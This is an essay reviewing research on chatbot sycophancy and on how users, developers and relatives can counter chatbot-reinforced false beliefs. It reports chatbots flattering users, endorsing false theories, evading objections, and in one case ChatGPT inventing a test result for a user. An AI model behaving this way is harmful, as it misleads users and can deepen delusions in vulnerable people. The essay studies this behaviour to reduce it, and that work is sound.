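Some people recognize flattery and still prefer it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, who read pairs of chatbot replies to 11 requests, with one manipulative reply in each pair. Participants who recognized the manipulation still preferred that reply in 57 of 310 cases (18%). When the manipulation was excessive flattery, they preferred it in 8 of 25 cases (32%).

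In the flattery scenario, the chatbot gave an inflated estimate of the user's IQ. One participant didn't entirely believe it but still wanted an exact number. Another described such flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Telling people like this that chatbots flatter may not help them much, because they already know.

The percentages are rough. The paper reports that only 17 of the 34 participants noticed the flattery, yet it gives the preferences of 25 who recognized it. The interviewers explained the manipulation to people who had missed it, which may account for the difference. Participants were also judging invented conversations and had no theory of their own to defend.

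Comparing the two replies led one participant to self-doubt, which suspicion had not done. In a scenario where the user had stopped taking medication, the participant found the chatbot's praise heart-warming, but after reading the more cautious reply beside it, asked, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" A user in an ordinary chat sees only one of the two replies.

An experiment in Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) appears to show people following a chatbot they distrust. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to consult it for the first question but could choose whether to do so for the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 whose version always agreed with them.

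Half of each group never learned the correct answers. In that half of the flattered group, 16 people followed the chatbot on all three questions, although 15 of them called it unreliable and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. An agreeable chatbot repeats the user's first answer, so following it meant keeping that answer, and these people may have ignored the chatbot completely. If so, their behavior was consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a source they considered worthless should not change their beliefs.

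Reported trust in the chatbot fell significantly among flattered participants who saw the correct answers (p = .0016), but not among those who didn't (p = .26). Carro's results don't directly support either claim, but they suggest that distrusting a chatbot can leave a false belief unchanged if the user already held it before the conversation.

### When the chatbot disagrees

On average, being challenged by a chatbot doesn't make people more certain of their views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots about political topics. Sycophantic chatbots made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

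This is good evidence that sycophancy can harden a belief, as the confirming examples did in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. It conflicts somewhat with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that ordinary sycophantic chatbots brought people's decisions closer together, possibly because most people have held their political views for years, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only just formed their leanings. Someone deep in a spiral is more like a committed partisan in this respect.

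The effect of the disagreeable chatbots matters more for pushback. It implies that a user whose doubt makes the chatbot genuinely change sides will probably become less sure of her theory. The experiments don't show what happens when she objects and the chatbot keeps defending the theory, and the stronger claim depends on that case.

A skeptical user may also distrust the wrong chatbot. In the experiments covered earlier through PsyPost, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as the unbiased ones. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in trust, with participants rating a chatbot that opposed them 4.56 on average and one that reinforced their views 5.17. They trusted a balanced chatbot most (5.49), so people don't simply trust whichever source agrees with them most. Some also thought the opposing chatbot reasoned well but was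 rigid.

Confidence can rise even when the chatbot doesn't flatter. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday questions with chatbots ranging from objective to highly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise didn't differ significantly between chatbots (p = .298), though participants found the objective one less respectful. A user who feels surer after arguing with a chatbot might therefore have gained just as much confidence from an ordinary chat with it. However, the discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, and longer ones might have revealed a difference between the chatbots.

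### Ten minutes of spoken argument

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a study of voice conversations, comes closer to a real argument. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers told the chatbot to maintain one position, told it to maintain the opposite one, or gave it no instruction about which side to take.

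Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the chatbot held that position and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it held that one. A chatbot with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". In the "not far enough" and no-position conditions, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved further than those who agreed. Those who agreed had less room to move, but if backfire were common, those who disagreed should have moved away from the chatbot's position.

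A language model judged 87% to 98% of the conversations to be sycophantic, depending on the condition. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change (b = −0.05, p = .84), but it was associated with users enjoying the conversation more and seeing the chatbot as more persuasive and more aligned with them.

This is weaker evidence that flattery is harmless than it seems. Only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy, so the comparison group was small. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.4 points, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of the "too far" chatbot. One would also expect flattery to push people on opposite sides in opposite directions, which a single average could hide. Frantzi and colleagues checked for this, and their estimate pointed slightly toward moderation but was not significant (p = .15).

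The study also recorded how the chatbot handled objections. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed, compared with 91.7% of those who agreed. It hedged in 89% of these conversations and changed the subject in 55%. When it argued the other side, it engaged with the reasons of 82.7% of the people who disagreed and cited evidence more often, in 98% of conversations compared with 88%.

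Arguing with GPT-4o didn't reliably produce a better defense. When it took the position it seemed less able to support, its replies were mostly evasive, and participants' opinions moved less. Yet they rated it about equally persuasive whichever side it took. This is some evidence against the stronger claim, because it suggests that a defense can sound convincing without changing many minds. But participants were arguing against a position the researchers had assigned to the chatbot, whereas a user in a spiral doubts a theory she partly believes and may want to be talked out of her doubt.

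### Whether a warning would help

Warnings about sycophancy are meant to make naive users more like Chandra and colleagues' informed user, who spirals much less often but still does sometimes. The reported experiments with people do not include the most direct test, which would be to warn a random half of the participants about sycophancy and then compare what the two halves believed.

Indirect evidence is mixed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for how familiar people were with AI and whether they thought the replies came from an AI or a person. Labeling a chatbot as an AI would therefore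 probably not be enough to prevent these effects, though a specific warning about flattery might do better.

Experience with chatbots may help somewhat. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, sycophancy harmed the accuracy of frequent chatbot users' beliefs less than that of other users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, it likewise did less harm to weekly users' decisions. But the frequent users in Bo and colleagues' experiment were no more likely to notice which chatbot was flattering them, so their protection may not have come from conscious suspicion.

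The content of a warning probably matters too. Warning users to distrust compliments will prepare them for the praising chatbot in Sun and Wang's study, which people already found inauthentic, but not for the one that simply agreed. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts hardened attitudes more than validation did. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports a similar explanation for Cheng and colleagues' results: the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. A warning should therefore tell people to look for what a reply leaves out. This is harder than spotting praise because users must already know some of the missing facts or find them elsewhere.

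## What users can do that doubting inside the chat cannot

A user who suspects that a chatbot has left something out can ask it, but the answer will depend on what she has already written in that chat and what the chatbot has already endorsed. People recommend many other steps, from rewording the question to calling an expert. The main test of each is whether it brings in evidence that doesn't depend on what she has already said.

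### What a yes and a no are worth

Suppose a chatbot's honest replies endorse 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If only 40% of its replies are honest and the other 60% just agree with the user, it will endorse 96% of true claims (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) and 68% of false ones (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2).

| Reply | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, from an always honest chatbot | 90% | 20% | multiplies them by 4.5 |
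| Yes, when 60% of replies simply agree | 96% | 68% | multiplies them by 1.4 |
| No, from an always honest chatbot | 10% | 80% | divides them by 8 |
| No, when 60% of replies simply agree | 4% | 32% | divides them by 8 |

A user who is 50% sure of her theory should rise to 59% after a yes from the flattering chatbot, compared with 82% if the chatbot were always honest. A no should take her down to 11% in both cases, because only an honest reply can be a no. But flattery makes a no less likely. If her theory is false, an honest chatbot would say no 80% of the time, and this one would say no 32% of the time. A good defense raises her chance of getting a no when her theory is false.

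The 60% figure is illustrative. It falls within the 50% to 70% range that Chandra and colleagues take from earlier tests of several models, but it is probably too high for ordinary use of current models. An Anthropic study quoted by Willison (2026) found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). These are shares of conversations, but if the same rates applied to replies, a yes would multiply the odds by 3.3 at 9% and by 1.9 at 38%.

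Asking again in the same chat adds very little, because the same model is responding to the same conversation, which now includes its own earlier yeses. A user who gets ten yeses and multiplies her odds by 1.4 each time goes from 50% to 97%. That would be correct only if each answer were independently flattering or honest, and each honest answer came from a new judgment. Suppose instead that 60% of chats are flattering from beginning to end. Ten straight yeses then occur in 74% of chats about true claims (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰) and 60% of chats about false ones, so they multiply the odds by only 1.23. That is less than a single yes is worth, because unbroken agreement is itself a sign of a flattering chat. If the honest judgment is also fixed for the whole chat, ten yeses are worth exactly as much as one. She should therefore end up between 55% and 59%.

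### "Are you flattering me?"

A user who asks a chatbot whether it is flattering her gets almost no independent evidence. A flattering chatbot and an honest one will both usually deny it, so a denial barely changes the odds that she is being flattered. A confession is also weak evidence if the chatbot tends to go along with accusations, as ChatGPT seems to have done with Torres.

The question can also come across as a request for comfort. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same personal dilemmas and doubtful opinions in eight wordings. Asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the replies more sycophantic than a neutral wording. Mentioning that other people might disagree tended to make them less sycophantic.

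Newer models resist some obvious requests for agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. Many recent models were less likely to agree when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked "Is Luna the better choice?". But "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, and raised it even in the models that most resisted "right?". If these models had learned to ignore what the user wants to hear, they would resist both wordings, so they seem to be reacting to particular phrasing.

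Sounding unsure is not a reliable defense either. In Parikh's tests, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the version with "right?". Part of this gap may arise because models can read "maybe" as asking whether Luna *might* be better, which is easy to agree with. But on factual questions, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) found in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* that an opinion introduced with "I am not very sure" swayed models less than any other wording. A user can avoid the problem by leaving her opinion out.

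### Telling the chatbot to be critical

Telling a chatbot to be critical gives it no new facts, but it may get the chatbot to use knowledge it had left out while flattering the user. How well this works varies a lot between models. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, with a hint that the answer was either yes or no, and compared how often the models said yes under each hint. Adding "Do not be sycophantic" reduced the hint's effect in some models and increased it in others. It helped least when the hint sounded most certain, which is how someone in a false-belief spiral is likely to write.

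A more elaborate prompt with ten worked examples worked better. In each example, the model identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then decided. This prompt brought the effect of the hint close to zero in most models, and Bhalla and Gligorić report that the models still responded to real evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to answer against the hints on these questions, did so even more. A user can apply the same idea without the examples by asking, "What would you have told me if I had said the opposite?"

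The newest models may follow a simple instruction more reliably. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-6-Astra to prioritize accuracy nearly eliminated its sycophancy, but those conversations were short. Luthra's corrections, including an instruction to be honest, lost their effect within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the theory.

Criticism is also weaker evidence when the user has asked for it. If a chatbot told to find faults objects to 95% of false theories and 70% of true ones, its objection divides the odds that a theory is true by less than 1.4. The user will learn more from the content of the objection than from the fact that the chatbot objected. If the chatbot names a known result that contradicts her theory, she can look it up.

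### Asking a neutral question

The best-tested change of wording is asking a question instead of stating a belief. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. They sent all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Replies to the questions scored near zero, while replies to the statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24% of the scale). Convictions ("I am convinced that ...") drew more sycophancy than beliefs, and beliefs drew more than plain statements.

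Dubois and colleagues also had models turn a user's statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewording, so the answering model never saw the original statement. This suggests that hiding the user's view helps, beyond any benefit from phrasing it as a question.

Some of the difference comes from the measure itself. A reply can't score high for excessive agreement with a view the user never stated, so a low score doesn't show that the answer was right. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the work for general readers, also notes that the prompts were single messages on topics without a clear factual answer. Seo and colleagues partly fill this gap by testing 14 open models on 42,000 factual questions. Every model was most accurate when the user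 suggested the right answer, least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one, and in between when the user suggested nothing. A user with a false belief therefore gets more accurate answers by not stating it.

People find it hard to ask a neutral question about something they already believe. Batista and Griffiths point out that chatbots tend to say yes both to "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" and to the same question with "shorter". They also cite research in which people searched the web for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" and didn't recognize that their searches were biased.

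Even a question that sounds open can lead a chatbot to say yes. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?", models said yes 71% of the time. Since the study asked the same question about each alternative, the models must often have approved both. A user can check for this by asking the opposite question in a separate chat. If the chatbot says that tide tables can predict earthquakes and also that they can't, she should ignore both answers.

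She also needs to ask the neutral question in a chat that doesn't already contain her view. If she asks "Do tide tables predict earthquakes?" after a week of discussing the formula in the same chat, her earlier messages still reveal what she believes.

### Starting a fresh chat as if the claim were someone else's

A new chat removes the old messages, as long as the chatbot's memory is off. Many chatbots store notes about their users and add them to later conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students and compared the personal advice models gave with and without a memory profile based on that use. The profile increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in the newer GPT-5.1.

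A chatbot can be more likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief when it works from stored notes than when it reads the full conversation. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), simulated users expressed a mistaken belief in a short chat, and a model then answered a related question. On moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up a correct answer for the user's mistaken one 1.6% of the time when it could read the whole chat, and 40.2% of the time when it got notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. Bensal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the summarizing step, which tends to record what the user believed and drop the context that corrected it.

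With GPT-5.2 and the same memory system, the rate was almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake in the earlier chat (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). When the user explicitly accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. So a user who has changed her mind is better off saying so plainly before she leaves, or deleting the notes. These simulated users admitted they had been wrong, so a half-hearted doubt may not have the same effect. The tests also used separate memory products rather than the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude.

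Presenting the theory as someone else's helps only a little. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only slightly, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The effect also depends on who is credited. In Seo and colleagues' tests, models gave the right answer 57% of the time when the user offered no opinion. A wrong answer credited to an expert lowered this by 16 percentage points, and one introduced with "we think" lowered it by 29. A wrong answer credited to ChatGPT lowered accuracy less than one credited to any other outside source. It is safest to credit the theory to nobody and riskiest to call it "our theory", which may come naturally after weeks of working on it with a chatbot.

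A new chat can assess a claim without the influence of the old conversation, and Luthra's models correctly criticized delusional claims when they were given them in isolation. But the new chat relies on the user's description. If the old chatbot invented a successful test and the user reports it as fact, the new chat will start from that falsehood. Starting over also doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge, and Tran found that it fixed none of a model's persistent errors.

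### Asking a different model

A second model may give less flattering answers and draw on different information. In the 60% example, two yeses from fully independent models would multiply the odds by 2. If shared training data and tendencies gave the second reply a 50% chance of simply matching the first, the two yeses would multiply the odds by about 1.65. If the second reply always matched the first, it would add no evidence.

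Models share many of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of all questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

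For numerical estimates, a standard formula shows how much the overlap matters. If $N$ answers have errors with an average correlation of $r$, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent answers:

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cited a range for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in rough estimates of unknown quantities. The last column of the table applies the formula.

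| Answers | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the same small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Thirty from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| One each from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| One each from three human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

These figures concern factual mistakes, but a spiral also involves flattery and a long history of endorsements. A second model that sees only the claim has none of that history, so much of the benefit Brooks got from Gemini may have come from the fresh start. A new ChatGPT conversation might have helped him too.

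Asking several models works better as a search for objections than as a vote. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, even though the majority was often wrong. But a user may search for approval instead. In the 60% example, asking three independent models gives her a 97% chance of at least one yes to a false theory. She should decide beforehand which models to ask and count every answer.

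### Naming an outside test in advance

The result of a test in the world doesn't depend on what the user has told a chatbot. Suppose she uses the formula to predict which region will have a large earthquake next month, writes the prediction down, and checks beforehand that a random guess would be right 10% of the time. If a sound formula would be right 90% of the time, a failed prediction divides her odds that the formula is sound by 9. A no from the chatbot is about equally strong evidence, but if the formula is worthless, she has a 90% chance of seeing the prediction fail and only a 32% chance of getting a no from the flattering chatbot.

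A user has to specify the test in advance because a fluent chatbot can explain away almost any result afterwards. She should also write down what would count as failure and what she will do if the test fails. Micky Small's failed meeting at the beach was a clear result, but it didn't end her spiral.

People tend to check cases that fit their theory, as they do in the 2-4-6 puzzle. Batista and Griffiths note that this can be an efficient way to learn about something rare, but it misleads when many rival theories predict the same result. Predicting a magnitude 5 earthquake somewhere in the world this week is a poor test of a theory, because one nearly always happens.

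The user should also run the test herself or ask someone else to. If the chatbot does it, it may invent the result, as ChatGPT did for Brooks. Some beliefs can't be tested safely (Torres had asked ChatGPT whether he could fly). Others, such as the belief that a hidden group is watching her, can be made to fit any result. No trial seems to have studied this step with people in false-belief spirals, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on how often the chatbot was the only source of evidence in the reported cases.

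### Asking a person, or stopping

A knowledgeable person has training and experience from outside the chat, and in the forecasting data, people's errors overlap less than chatbots' errors do. An expert can also ask about what the user left out. But people flatter too, and a friend who hears only her summary may be no more independent than a fresh chat. Brooks's best friend was drawn into the theory himself. The person should know the subject and have no reason to please her. Experts often ignore unsolicited theories, so someone she can reach, such as a teacher at a local college, may be more useful than a famous scientist. She should send the claim and the raw evidence, not a letter the chatbot wrote.

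Closing the chat prevents further endorsements and gives her time to sleep and come across other evidence. But if she is 95% sure when she leaves, the break itself gives her no reason to be less sure. If she returns to the same chat a month later, the chatbot will continue from the same history. Stopping is more likely to help if she deletes the notes in the chatbot's memory and uses the time to talk to someone.

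### Whether users or developers should fix it

One argument for leaving this to developers is that even informed users run a small risk, which adds up across many people. Suppose 100,000 of a billion users, or one in 10,000, would spiral. If half of them learned these steps and the steps halved their risk, 75,000 would still spiral. The steps are also hard to get right, as the conflicting results on sounding unsure show, and nobody can expect ordinary users to keep up with how each new model responds to "right?" and "maybe?". A company that relies on warnings can also end up blaming the people it harmed for wording their messages badly.

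Developers can make some of these changes for everyone. Dubois and colleagues suggest a standing instruction that makes the chatbot turn statements into questions before answering, which would also protect people who have never heard of sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems did less harm when they stored the chatbot's side of the conversation as well as the user's. Penn State reports that the memory profile researchers suggest chatbots could flag replies in which they agree too much, and users could have more control over how models use personal context. The researchers interviewed by Stanford HAI want developers to test for delusional spirals and possibly detect them in live conversations, though they acknowledge this raises privacy concerns. They also want lawmakers to set clear rules for what happens when a user shows signs of self-harm or violence.

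The case for teaching users anyway is that developers haven't solved the problem and may never do so. All 14 models in Seo and colleagues' study followed users' opinions to some degree. The larger ones were better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at recovering from their own errors. Parikh warns that a model trained against one form of leading question may appear fixed in tests but still give way to a tentative user. Companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious about reducing flattery, because people rate flattering replies highly. And many people use open models, which nobody can update remotely after they are downloaded.

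The arguments for developers' responsibility seem stronger, mainly because developers' fixes reach the people least able to protect themselves. But teaching users to start a fresh chat or test a claim outside the chat costs little and doesn't have to wait for developers. It will probably help most before a spiral begins, when users can still treat these steps as routine checks.

### When the user can't do any of this

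Someone deep in a spiral may see no reason to check. She may think a fresh chat lacks the special connection she has built, or that experts are part of a cover-up. Lack of sleep, mania or psychosis can also make it impossible to weigh evidence calmly. At that point, other people have to notice the problem. A clean medical history shouldn't reassure them, since most of the patients in the Vanderbilt records were having a first psychotic episode.

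Mental health organizations' general advice for relatives of people with delusions predates chatbots but seems to apply here. They recommend listening calmly, without arguing about the belief or pretending to share it. A relative can acknowledge the fear or excitement ("that sounds frightening") and ask about sleep, food, money and any plans the person has made. If the belief is fixed or the person is barely sleeping, relatives should help arrange a medical assessment soon, because earlier treatment of a first psychosis tends to lead to better outcomes. If anyone may be in danger, relatives should call emergency services.

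The advice against arguing applies to fixed delusions. Someone who has only begun to take a strange theory seriously may still welcome an objection, and a relative can offer to enter the claim into a new chat with them or help set up a test. Relatives can also ask to see the conversation, since a doctor may learn more from it than from the person's own account. There seem to be no trials of how relatives should respond to chatbot-reinforced beliefs, such as whether taking the chatbot away helps the person or leads them to use it secretly.
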